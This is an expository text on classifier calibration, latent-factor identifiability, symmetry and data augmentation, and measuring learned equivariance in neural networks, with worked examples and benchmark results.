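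To see why, suppose the inputs are photographs of the tiles instead of perfect pictures. Each photograph shows different scratches and specks of dust, so it occurs only once in the training data, with one label. With 5% of the tiles upside down, a photograph of what looks like a 6 should get a probability of 0.95 for "6". But a flexible encoder can tell all the training photographs apart, so the classifier can lower the loss further by giving every recorded label a probability close to 1.

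If each input has one label, the loss also favors giving every input in a class the same representation. In the one-number example, a positive input at r adds ln(1+e^−2r) to the loss, which is 0.127 at r = 1 and 0.0025 at r = 3. This amount falls as r grows, whatever the input looks like. If r cannot exceed 3, the loss is lowest when all positive inputs have r = 3. For representations with more dimensions and a limit on vector length, Dhuliawala and colleagues find that the classes' weight vectors spread as far apart as possible, and every representation points in the same direction as its class's weight vector. For three classes in a plane, the directions are 120 degrees apart. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

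In a collapsed representation, a clear photograph of a mug and a barely recognizable one occupy the same point and get the same confidence. According to Dhuliawala and colleagues, complete collapse doesn't happen in practice. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier that represented each image with two numbers, and the points within each class stayed somewhat spread out, although they did not follow the anticipated distribution. They conjecture that collapse is incomplete because encoders are continuous and because training penalizes large weights and usually stops early.

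### Training toward the anticipated distribution

Their remedy, variational classification, specifies a Gaussian for each class, with a mean and variance learned from the data, and penalizes the encoder when its outputs for that class depart from the Gaussian. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the encoder's outputs, of the log of the ratio of their density to the Gaussian density. Running the encoder produces samples but not a formula for their density, so the team trains a small extra classifier for each class to distinguish the encoder's outputs from random draws from the Gaussian. An ideal classifier's log-odds would equal the log ratio in the penalty, so the encoder is trained to reduce them.

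One part of the penalty pulls representations toward regions where the Gaussian is dense, and the other spreads them out. Without the second part, a class could still collapse, but to a different point.

The two parts together still don't produce an exact match. At the optimum for inputs with a single label, the empirical density of a class is proportional to the Gaussian multiplied by the layer's probability for that class. In the one-number example, with the Gaussians held at ±1, the log-odds among the training representations would be 4r, but the layer would still output log-odds of 2r, so it would be underconfident on those representations. Dhuliawala and colleagues leave it to future work to find an objective that makes both the distributions and the probabilities correct.

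They measured calibration by sorting predictions into 20 groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table compares standard and variational training, with values in percent. The first three rows use familiar kinds of images. In the fourth, a network predicts whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, and the test pairs come from more diverse sources than the training pairs. In the last, a network predicts whether tissue images show cancer, and the test images come from hospitals absent from the training data.

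| Test | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, variational | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.7 | 59.3 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Sentence pairs, new sources | 71.2 | 71.2 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Tissue images, new hospitals | 79.2 | 84.5 | 8.4 | 1.8 |

Calibration improved in every row, while accuracy hardly changed except on the tissue images. That exception could be due to chance, since the networks were trained on only 1,000 images and the two accuracies have standard errors of 2.8 and 4.0 points. On artificially corrupted images, the variational networks were also about as accurate as the standard ones, and their calibration error stayed lower as the corruption increased.

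The version with only the pull toward the Gaussian had a calibration error of 19.6% on CIFAR-100, worse than standard training, as one would expect if a lack of spread causes the overconfidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the pull alone lowered the error from 12.3% to 8.75%, so a lack of spread can't fully explain the overconfidence.

Aligning the distributions is also not always the best way to improve calibration. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of randomly thinned copies of the network gave a calibration error of 1.4%, compared with 5.1% for the variational version, but lowered accuracy by about three points. Variational training also did not make it easier to recognize inputs from outside the training distribution. The variational network's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the standard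 network. When CIFAR-100 images replaced the house numbers, the variational network did slightly worse than the standard one.

### When the representation matches the world

These results concern the distribution of r. We can use them to learn about hidden factors z, such as pose or lighting, only if we know how r depends on z. Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that r may correspond to z if a few hidden factors produce each input and the chosen class distributions are correct. For natural images, where the hidden factors include every blade of grass, they think r is more plausibly a complicated function of many factors.

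Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classification training can recover the hidden factors under the following conditions:

- The hidden factors form a point z on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions.
- Each class c has a direction v_c, and the differences between these directions span all d dimensions, which takes at least d+1 classes.
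- The classes are equally common, and the points of class c cluster around its direction with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian on a sphere, and κ sets how tight the clusters are.
- A continuous process turns z into the input, and no two values of z give the same input.
- Training finds a continuous encoder with d outputs, and a layer, that reach the lowest possible expected loss.

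At that minimum, the layer's probabilities equal the true ones. The layer's log-odds between classes a and b are (w_a − w_b)·r, apart from a scaling factor that the weights can absorb. Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds as κ(v_a − v_b)·z, because the classes are equally common. Therefore

(w_a − w_b)·r = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

for every pair of classes. Since the differences between the class directions span all d dimensions, these equations determine z once r is known, and the solution is a fixed linear formula. The encoder has recovered the hidden factors up to a linear transformation, which can rotate, stretch and mix them.

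For example, if the factors were size and height, the two entries of r might be size plus height and size minus height, so neither entry would be a factor by itself. Someone who knows the true size and height of a few objects can work out the formula that recovers both factors from r, but r alone doesn't show which combination is size.

This theorem is consistent with neural collapse because the two start from opposite premises. The theorem assumes that the classes overlap, so some labels are truly uncertain and the encoder has to preserve degrees of uncertainty. If every input had one certain label, the true log-odds would be infinite and the equation would have no solution.

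Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data by predicting the true factors from r with a linear formula. With five dimensions, 100 classes and moderately tight clusters (κ = 10), the formula explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. Recovery fell to 82% with 20 dimensions and to 66% with much tighter clusters (κ = 50), although both settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data. Tighter clusters make labels more certain, so training may have done less to preserve differences within a class, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The team also broke the assumption about the clusters' shape. Gaussian clusters made almost no difference (99.6%), but clusters from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, reduced recovery to 85%.

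A convolutional network trained only to classify rendered images also had representations from which other properties could be predicted. In one set of three-dimensional shapes, the correlation between true and predicted object size was 0.99 using the representation and 0.21 using the raw pixels. This is evidence that networks retain such information, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. Another set, dSprites, has only three shapes, so the differences between its class directions span at most two dimensions, and knowing the shape doesn't help predict the position. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the representation to contain the position, yet the correlation for position was 0.99. Position was easy to predict anyway, since even raw pixels gave 0.92.

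The team also tested human-annotated factors on ImageNet photographs. Linear formulas could detect most of them significantly better than chance, but some, such as unusual brightness, could also be detected from untrained networks or raw pixels. For the rendered images, the team left out factors that wrap around, such as orientation. They also note that the possible poses of an object do not form the kind of sphere the theorem requires.

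### Why recovering the factors does not recover their prior

The von Mises-Fisher clusters are themselves a latent prior, which the theorem takes as given. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, show how much of it is unnecessary. When the hidden factors cause the label, as when someone looks at a photograph and labels what is in it, they allow any distribution p(z). They require only that the true label probabilities have the softmax form, with scores W*z for some matrix W*. If r has at least as many entries as there are independent directions of z that affect the label, the best encoder produces

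r = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed matrix and ν(z) is any addition that the softmax layer ignores. With fewer entries, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In an experiment with eight relevant directions, a nonlinear encoder achieved a lower loss than a linear one when r had two, four or six entries, under all three latent distributions they tried. With eight or ten entries, both came close to the best possible loss.

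The formula for r doesn't involve p(z). Mugs might mostly stand upright in one world and often lie on their sides in another. If every arrangement occurs in both worlds and has the same label probabilities in each, the same encoder and layer are optimal in both. So even reading every hidden factor from r would not reveal how common the classifier implicitly assumes each arrangement to be. The prior p(z) is free here in the same way that the function h was in Bayes' rule.

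The theorem also guarantees less for nuisance variables than for the factors that decide the class. If lighting has no effect on the label probabilities, Az contains nothing about it. Lighting may still appear in ν(z), or the encoder may discard it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes this point more generally. If we append the camera angle to any classifier's representation and give the new entry zero weight in the last layer, every output stays the same, but the representation now contains a nuisance variable that it may have lacked before. So finding a factor in r doesn't show that the classifier uses it, and we can't tell from the outputs alone whether r contains it.

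Separating the mixtures into individual factors takes further assumptions. Zhou and Klindt prove that, under certain conditions, each entry of r matches one hidden factor, up to its scale. The proof assumes that the label is generated first and the factors then follow certain exponential distributions, that r has exactly as many entries as there are factors, and that training keeps those entries nonnegative and small. In simulations, training recovered the individual factors when the entries were kept nonnegative, though it converged slowly, and failed to recover them without that restriction.

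Statistical models of the inputs themselves give some reason for optimism about learning p(z). *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies models in which the latent distribution is unknown and must be learned with the rest of the model. Exact identification fails almost everywhere, but the remaining ambiguity is small when there are many observed variables. However, these models describe the full distribution of the observed variables, whereas a softmax classifier represents only the probability of each label given an input.

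The recovery theorems for classifiers also do not cover the cases where the latent prior matters most. Both theorems require every input to determine its hidden factors, but a picture of a tile without a line does not determine them.

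## When does a symmetry assumption help, and when does it mislead?

Classifiers pick up many assumptions by accident, but designers also build some in. A common one is a symmetry, such as the assumption that it doesn't matter which way up a picture is. "Doesn't matter" can mean two things here, and a classifier may suit only one of them.

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every transformation in the set, and the combined effect of any two. The four quarter-turns of a picture (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form one such group. The orbit of a picture is the set of versions the group produces from it, which here are its four rotations. Write gx for the picture x after the transformation g. The two claims are:

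- Label invariance: x and gx have the same correct label. A mug on its side is still a mug.
- Distributional symmetry: x and gx are equally common, so p(gx) = p(x).

A baseball keeps its label when turned, and its orientations are all equally common in photographs. A mug also keeps its label when turned, but photographs show mugs upright much more often than on their sides. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference in frequency distributional symmetry breaking.

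The tiles without a line show that distributional symmetry can hold without label invariance. Since 6s and 9s are equally common, a half-turn leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. But if every tile lies upright, a half-turn also changes every 6 into a 9 and every 9 into a 6. A classifier that gives a picture the same label after a half-turn is then right only half the time, although one that distinguishes the two orientations could always be right.

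Dian Wang and colleagues call a built-in symmetry correct if the true labels share it, and incorrect if the labels violate it, as they do for these tiles. They call it extrinsic if the transformation produces inputs that never occur in the data. For example, if every mug in a dataset stands upright, the data can't show whether a classifier's assumptions about mugs on their sides are right.

### Building the symmetry in

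An architecture can guarantee that a classifier's answers are invariant. The simplest way is to run a network on all four 90-degree rotations of a picture and average the outputs. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees only reorders the four runs, so the average stays the same. Some tasks need equivariance instead. For example, a molecule's dipole moment is an arrow describing how its electric charge is distributed, so if the molecule turns, the predicted arrow should turn with it.

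An invariant classifier can give correct outputs even if some orientations are rare, as long as the label probabilities are the same throughout each orbit. But it can't learn from how common each orientation is. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for equivariant networks trained with a loss that is also unaffected by the transformation. Rotating each training example by a different amount leaves the loss the same for every setting of the weights, so gradient descent, the usual training method, takes exactly the same steps. A network trained on upright mugs therefore ends up identical to one trained on the same mugs in random orientations.

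Data augmentation takes another route. Each time the training procedure uses an example, it first applies a random transformation. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that this amounts to replacing the loss L(θ, x), where θ stands for the network's weights, with its average over the group:

L̄(θ, x) = ∫ L(θ, gx) dQ(g)

For a finite group, Q is usually the uniform distribution. For an infinite group, such as all rotations in three dimensions, the Haar measure plays the same role. If a mug appears in its four orientations with frequencies 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, each orientation appears in the training data with frequency 0.25 after augmentation. Mugs remain as common as before relative to bowls. Augmentation therefore trains the network on a uniform latent prior over each orbit. Because it copies the label to every rotated version,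 it also teaches label invariance, but a trained network may still classify rotations of the same object differently.

### What symmetric data guarantee

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate exactly how much invariance helps when both claims hold. Take any predictor f and let f̄ be its average over each orbit. The remainder, f⊥ = f − f̄, measures how much the predictor's answers vary within an orbit. If the true function is invariant and the data are distributionally symmetric, then

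error(f) − error(f̄) = average of (f⊥)²

where the error is the mean squared error. Averaging therefore never hurts, and it helps whenever f is not already invariant.

To see why the data must be symmetric, suppose an orbit contains two pictures whose correct output is 1, and the predictor outputs 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The average is 0.7, so f⊥ is +0.3 for the first picture and −0.3 for the second. If the pictures are equally common, averaging reduces the error from (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18 to 0.09. The gain is 0.09, or 0.3², as the formula predicts. But if the first picture makes up 95% of the data, averaging raises the error from 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018 to 0.09, even though the correct output is still 1 for both pictures. The error rises because averaging spreads the mistake on the rare picture to the common one.

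In the proof, the difference between the true function and f̄ is constant within an orbit, and f⊥ sums to zero over the orbit. Their product therefore averages to zero if every member of the orbit has the same weight, but it may not if the weights differ.

Elesedy and Zaidi also work out the expected gain for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. With d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, n > d+1 examples and label noise of variance σ², averaging the fitted predictor reduces its expected error by

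σ² a / (n − d − 1)

where a is the number of dimensions of the weights that the symmetry rules out. Suppose there are 10 features and 31 examples. If the order of the features doesn't matter, an invariant predictor must give all 10 the same weight, so a = 9 and the gain is 0.45σ². If the symmetry only flips the sign of one feature, a = 1 and the gain is 0.05σ². The gain shrinks as the number of examples grows, since a predictor with enough data can learn the symmetry by itself.

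Real data are rarely exactly symmetric. Chen and colleagues find that when data are approximately symmetric, averaging over orbits reduces variance but introduces bias. The bias depends on how far the data are from their transformed copies, so measuring that distance is useful.

### A test for distributional symmetry

Lawrence and colleagues measure it by splitting a dataset at random into two halves and applying a random transformation to each input in one half. They then train a small network to predict which half an input came from, and use its accuracy on held-out inputs as the score. The test needs no labels from the original task.

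If all orientations are equally common, random rotation doesn't change the distribution, so no network can do better than 50%. For an orbit with r members that occur with frequencies θ₁ to θᵣ, the ideal score is

1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ)

An input is version i from the original half with probability ½θᵢ, and version i from the rotated half with probability ½ × 1/r. The best guess for each version is the half with the larger probability, so the smaller one is the probability of error. The score is 1 minus the sum of these error probabilities over all versions.

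For the mug with frequencies 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the smaller of each frequency and 0.25 is 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. These minimums sum to 0.40, so the ideal score is 1 − 0.40/2 = 0.80. With uniform frequencies, the minimums sum to 1 and the score is 0.50. If the mug only ever appears in one orientation, the minimums sum to 0.25 and the score is 0.875. The score can't reach 1 because a random quarter-turn leaves the picture upright a quarter of the time. With an infinite group, a random rotation almost never leaves the picture upright, so the score can approach 1.

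A score near 100% under an infinite group doesn't mean that each object has only one orientation, because a dataset with two orientations per object could score just as high. A score near 50% can also mislead. In one artificial dataset, the points lie on two interleaved spirals, and the transformation moves points from one height to another. Each spiral occurs at only one height, so the orientations are about as far from uniform as possible. The network still scored only about 50%, because to detect that a point is at the wrong height, it has to identify which spiral the point belongs to, which is the hard part of the original task. Augmentation also hurt here, because it removed the easy cue of height and forced the classifier to separate the spirals by shape.

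### How symmetric are the benchmarks?

Lawrence and colleagues applied the test to several widely used datasets. They used quarter-turns for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and three-dimensional rotations for the others.

| Dataset | Contents | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 86.9 |
| ModelNet40 | Computer models of objects in 40 categories | 93.9 |
| QM9 | Small organic molecules | 98.3 |
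| MD17, aspirin | Snapshots from a simulation of one molecule | 97.9 |
| MD17, ethanol | Snapshots from a simulation of one molecule | 79.8 |
| OC20 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3 |
| OC20, molecules alone | The same molecules without the surfaces | 96.5 |

None of these datasets is close to symmetric, and MNIST nearly reaches its maximum of 87.5%. Network size made little difference. On QM9, a network with 27,000 weights scored 98.0%, and one with 3.2 million scored 98.4%.

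Some of these preferred orientations come from the world and others from how people prepared the data. Digits have a usual way up because people write them that way. The most common version of ModelNet40 contains pre-aligned objects. In OC20 the catalyst surfaces lie parallel to the same plane, and the software that generated the QM9 molecules may have aligned them. The same thing can happen with transformations other than rotation. In a dataset that describes crystals as text for language models, the order of the atoms should make no difference, but a network could distinguish the original order from a shuffled one 95% of the time.

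The theorems give reason to worry about augmentation on all of these datasets, but it clearly hurt on only one. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained and tested on original or randomly rotated inputs. It includes two types of network for ModelNet40.

| Trained on | Tested on | MNIST | ModelNet40, graph transformer | ModelNet40, plain transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 98.8 | 78.1 | 84.5 |
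| Rotated | Original | 97.6 | 62.0 | 76.8 |
| Original | Rotated | 40.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Rotated | Rotated | 97.6 | 62.4 | 75.7 |

On the original test sets, augmentation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MNIST and by 8 to 16 points on ModelNet40. An equivariant network also did poorly on ModelNet40, reaching 60.1% accuracy. The networks were fairly small, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute accuracies.

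For molecules, augmentation often helped even on the original test set. In QM9, a set of small molecules, it reduced the average error for the size of the dipole moment from 0.275 to 0.245 debye. In QM7b, another such set, it roughly halved the error for the dipole moment's components. For heat capacity in QM9, the difference was within the variation between runs.

### When orientation predicts the label

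*Distributional Symmetry-Breaking* (Lawrence, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why augmentation hurts only in some cases. Brown creepers walk up tree trunks, while nuthatches walk down them. Rotating a photograph doesn't change the bird's species, but the bird's orientation is still good evidence of what species it is.

Suppose creepers and nuthatches are equally common, 90% of creepers face up, and 90% of nuthatches face down. If a photograph shows only a silhouette facing up, the bird is a creeper with probability 0.9. A classifier that is invariant to orientation has to ignore this evidence, so its accuracy on silhouettes can't exceed 50% unless their shape also helps distinguish the species. If the plumage is visible, the classifier can still identify the bird, though plumage is harder to learn than orientation.

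Now suppose that 90% of each species face up. The photographs are just as far from distributional symmetry, but orientation no longer helps to tell the species apart, so ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy. Whether ignoring orientation does harm therefore depends on whether its distribution differs between classes, which the two-halves test can't show.

Lawrence and colleagues propose a second measure for this. A small equivariant network with random, untrained weights assigns an orientation to each input, and another network predicts the label from that orientation alone. They repeat the procedure with randomly rotated inputs, whose orientations carry no information about the label. The measure is the ratio between the two results, arranged so that values above 1 mean orientation helps predict the label.

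On ModelNet40, orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of about 1.4. For the three reported QM9 properties, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. These ratios are consistent with augmentation hurting performance on ModelNet40 but not on QM9.

They also created a case where orientation reveals the answer. They turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment lay along the same axis, which raised the ratio from 1.03 to 3.5. An ordinary network without augmentation then predicted the dipole moment with an average error of 0.037, down from 0.100 on the original orientations. This was slightly better than the equivariant network, whose error was 0.041 in both cases.

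The measure depends on how the untrained network happens to define orientation, and nobody has established a ratio above which invariance becomes harmful. It also worked poorly on MNIST, where four orientations can provide little information about ten digits.

A low ratio explains why augmentation does little harm, but not why it improves predictions for molecules that always come in similar orientations. One possibility is that networks build their predictions from small parts of an input, which occur in many orientations even when the whole does not. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into fragments, each an atom and its neighbors. The test score fell from 98.3% for whole molecules to 65.9% for fragments. Patches of ten neighboring points from ModelNet40 objects also scored low, at 55.6%, but augmentation hurt on that dataset, so local symmetry can't be the whole explanation.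 The experiment also doesn't establish that local symmetry causes the improvement on molecules.

### How augmentation can hurt when the true function is invariant

For linear regression, we can calculate how much a symmetry assumption helps or hurts. Lawrence and colleagues study ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, mostly in the limit where the penalty becomes very small. In their setup, the label is a weighted sum of invariant features plus noise. The setup also includes non-invariant features, which have no direct effect on the label but may be correlated with the invariant ones.

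In this setting, unlimited augmentation has the same effect as deleting the non-invariant features. For example, suppose the symmetry flips the sign of one feature. Augmentation then pairs each label equally often with the feature's original value and its negative, so the feature can't help predict the label.

If there are clearly fewer features than examples, augmentation always helps, because there is enough data to learn how the invariant features affect the label and the other features only add noise. Without augmentation, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is σ²d/(n−d−1), where n is the number of examples and d is the total number of features. With augmentation, it is σ²d₀/(n−d₀−1), where d₀ is the number of invariant features. With 23 examples and two features, one of them invariant, the error falls from 0.100σ² to 0.048σ².

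Averaging the predictor after training is riskier. Suppose the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. They are so similar that weights of 3 and −2 fit the data almost as well as the correct weights of 1 and 0, because the errors in the two weights nearly cancel. Averaging over the sign flip removes the second feature and leaves the first with a weight of 3, so the errors no longer cancel. The expected error is then 2.5σ², about 25 times as large as without averaging. Flipping the sign of one feature would reverse the correlation, so the data are not symmetric and Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee doesn't apply.

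Augmentation can hurt when there are more features than examples. One simulation had 100 examples and 500 features, 200 of them invariant. Fifty of the invariant features could each be strongly coupled to a non-invariant one, so that the two rose and fell together. The table applies the paper's formulas for large datasets to these proportions, with a true signal of strength 1. In the symmetric case, the features are independent and have equal variance. In the strongly coupled case, only the 50 coupled pairs vary much.

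| Features | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.80 + 0.25σ² | 0.50 + 1.00σ² |
| Strongly coupled | 1.25σ² | 2.00σ² |

The terms with σ² measure the effect of noise, and the other terms measure how much of the signal the learner misses. When there are more features than examples, the learner fits the noise in the training labels as well as the signal. If it has many spare features, it can spread that noise across them, so the noise has little effect on new predictions. Augmentation removes 300 of the 500 features and concentrates the noise in the rest.

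In the symmetric case, this drawback may be worth accepting, because having fewer features also makes the signal easier to find. With σ² = 0.25, augmentation reduces the total error from 0.86 to 0.75. The true function is also invariant in the strongly coupled case, but there 100 examples are enough, with or without augmentation, to learn the 50 directions that matter. Augmentation therefore only makes the noise worse, and the error rises from 0.31 to 0.50.

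Augmentation may not help even when the data are symmetric. If the number of invariant features is close to the number of examples, the error of a model trained with augmentation can grow without limit. These results describe linear models, which resemble neural networks only under certain conditions, so they show that augmentation can do harm but not how much it will do in a particular network.

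### Accuracy now or protection later

A loss on the present test set may be acceptable if the orientations are likely to change. On ModelNet40, the graph transformer lost 16 points on familiar orientations through augmentation but gained 45 on random ones. If a fraction q of future objects arrive in random orientations and the rest in the familiar ones, augmentation comes out ahead when

45.5q > 16.2(1−q)

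which means when q exceeds about 26%. For the plain transformer, the break-even point is about 10%, and for the MNIST network it is about 2%. So even a small chance of rotated digits would justify augmentation on MNIST, while for ModelNet40 the decision depends on the network and on how likely the change is.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend equivariant methods for anyone who needs to handle new orientations. For familiar data alone, they recommend caution if orientations are unevenly distributed and predict the labels. This advice assumes that rotating an input doesn't change its label, so it doesn't apply to the tiles without a line. Augmentation with rotations also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will handle changes in lighting or background.

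Augmentation can also be partial. Lawrence and colleagues used the network from the two-halves test to choose rotations for each training image, keeping only those that it scored as reasonably likely to come from the original data. They trained on 1,000 MNIST images in three versions, with no digits rotated, all digits rotated, or only the 3s, 4s and 5s rotated. In each version, accuracy was close to that of full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever was better. However, this method copies the orientation prior of the present data, so it offers little protection if that prior changes. Someone who expects a particular change could instead rotate the same share of training examples as they expect to be rotated in future data.

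## Which symmetries has a trained classifier learned?

Since augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance, someone has to measure which symmetries a trained classifier has learned.

What we can infer about a classifier's implicit assumptions from an invariance depends on how ambiguous the inputs are. Suppose a classifier gives a tile without a line the same digit probabilities before and after a half-turn. Since the two digits are equally common, those probabilities can be right only if both are 0.5. For that to be true, half the tiles must lie upside down, unless half are misdrawn. If the tile has a line, the same invariance is compatible with any fraction of upside-down tiles and implies only that turning a tile doesn't change its digit.

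### Comparing answers across an orbit

The most direct measurement is to transform an input and see how much the output changes. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, call their version the empirical equivariance deviation. For a finite group G and a sample D of inputs, the deviation from invariance is

1/(|D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(gx), f̂(x))

where f̂(x) is the average output over the orbit of x and m is a measure of distance. If the output should turn with the input, the formula compares f(gx) with the output for x after the same turn. The user therefore has to know the group beforehand, and also how each of its members should change the output.

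How invariant a network appears depends on the choice of m. For class probabilities, Kvinge and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose an untrained network gives "6" a probability of 0.51 for a numbered tile and 0.49 for the same tile upside down, while a trained network gives 0.99 and 0.90. The average deviation is about 0.0002 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. By this measure the untrained network is over 100 times closer to invariance, although only the trained network gives the right digit both times.

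Kvinge and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments, which used rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. They compared networks with random weights, ordinary convolutional networks trained with rotated digits, and networks with rotation equivariance built in. The random networks' probabilities changed far less under rotation than those of either trained type. The researchers suspect that an untrained network is simply insensitive to its input.

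They also measured invariance in the representation just before the last layer, dividing the distance between rotated versions of an image by the average distance between different images. If the representations of all images lie within 0.01 of one another, a rotation that moves a representation by 0.01 counts as a large change. By this measure, the random networks were much less invariant than the trained ones.

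The ordinary networks reached over 98% accuracy on rotated digits, but their convolutional layers did not become more equivariant during training. The networks' invariance seems to arise in the final layers. But the equivariance test assumed that each channel of a hidden layer rotates with the picture, so it could miss equivariance in a network where a rotation also mixes the channels.

### How fast the answer changes

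Rotations can be as small as one likes, so another option is to measure how fast the output changes as a turn begins. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, define

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(R_t)⁻¹ f(R_t x)] at t = 0

where R_t turns the input by an angle t and ρ(R_t)⁻¹ undoes the change that this turn should cause in the output. For class scores there is nothing to undo, so Lf is just the derivative of the scores with respect to the angle. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs. Computing it requires a differentiable network, a known transformation and a known rule for the output.

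A local measure can miss large changes. Suppose a classifier sees a 6 turned by an angle θ from upright and gives log-odds of 3 cos θ in favor of "6". The probability it assigns to "6" is 0.95 when the tile is upright and 0.05 after a half-turn. The derivative of the log-odds is −3 sin θ, which is zero at θ = 0. If every tile in the sample is exactly upright, the local error is zero even though a half-turn reverses the answer. An error of zero at every orientation would imply full invariance, but a dataset may not contain every orientation. However, Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with two other measures, which were based on shifting images by up to 10 pixels.

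An advantage of derivatives is that the chain rule splits the total error into contributions from each layer:

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

The first term is the error that the later layer f adds. The second is the error of the earlier layer h, which f amplifies or dampens according to its derivative df. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to steps that shrink the image and to nonlinear units such as ReLUs. In transformers, the step that cuts the image into patches contributed the most error.

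They argue that the main cause is aliasing, which happens when a pattern is too fine for the pixel grid. A row of eight pixels records a wave with seven cycles as a wave with one cycle. When the real wave moves right, the recorded one moves left, like wagon wheels that seem to turn backwards in a film. Nonlinear units create patterns this fine even if the image has none.

Gruver and colleagues then measured translation equivariance in 410 trained image classifiers. Vision transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolutional layers are designed for this symmetry and transformers are not. More accurate networks were also more equivariant, and the two types did not differ significantly at equal accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the transformer architecture itself makes a network more equivariant. Larger networks, more data and better training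 methods reduced equivariance error at least as much as a filter designed to prevent aliasing.

A transformer can also come close to the accuracy of specialized networks on a task with a clear symmetry. One fine-tuned on rotated digits had a test error of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks built to handle rotation.

### Recovering a symmetry nobody specified

Both of these methods test a transformation that the user has chosen. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, start from the trained network and look for transformations that leave its output unchanged. They describe a small linear transformation by a matrix h, called a generator, which moves an input x to x + t·hx for a small number t. The output F stays the same, to a first approximation, if

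Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

The derivatives and the inputs are known, so each data point gives one linear equation for the unknown entries of h.

For example, suppose a network has learned F = x₁² + x₂². Its derivatives are 2x₁ and 2x₂, and the equation becomes

2x₁² h₁₁ + 2x₁x₂ (h₁₂ + h₂₁) + 2x₂² h₂₂ = 0

This can hold for points in all directions only if h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 0 and h₂₁ = −h₁₂. Such a matrix moves every point at right angles to its position, and many small such steps add up to a rotation. The method therefore finds the rotational symmetry without requiring the user to specify it in advance.

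With real networks, the equations rarely have an exact solution. Moskalev and colleagues put the coefficients into a matrix with one row per data point and use singular value decomposition to find the h that comes closest. They square the smallest singular value and divide it by the number of data points to get the symmetry variance, which measures how much the output still changes. If the true symmetry is known, they also compute the symmetry bias, the distance between the recovered h and the nearest true generator.

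LieGG doesn't need a list of candidate symmetries, but it searches only linear transformations built up from small steps, which excludes reflections. That search is still too large for images, so the team allows only 2-by-2 matrices that act on pixel coordinates. These cover rotation, stretching and shearing, but not changes in lighting or background.

The data also limit what the equations can reveal. If some feature xⱼ is zero in every data point, all the coefficients of hᵢⱼ are zero too. The method then reports that transformations using this feature are symmetries, regardless of how the network would respond to other values of the feature.

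On an artificial regression task with a known rotation symmetry in five dimensions, LieGG recovered the correct generators from a trained network. On rotated digits, it found rotation in both a two-layer network and a six-layer one with four times as many weights, but the symmetry it found in the smaller network also included some scaling and shearing. Across networks of various sizes, test accuracy correlated with symmetry variance at −0.49 and with symmetry bias at −0.31. More accurate networks therefore tended to have learned the symmetry better, but some equally accurate networks had learned different symmetries.

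### Hidden layers with unknown rules

Inside a network, nobody specifies how a representation should change when the input turns. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, propose a test that doesn't need this rule. If a layer is equivariant, some reversible rule turns its representation Y of an input into its representation Y′ of the rotated input, so each determines the other. The normalized mutual information

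NMI = 2 I(Y;Y′) / [H(Y) + H(Y′)]

must then equal 1. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and the mutual information I(Y;Y′) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once Y′ is known.

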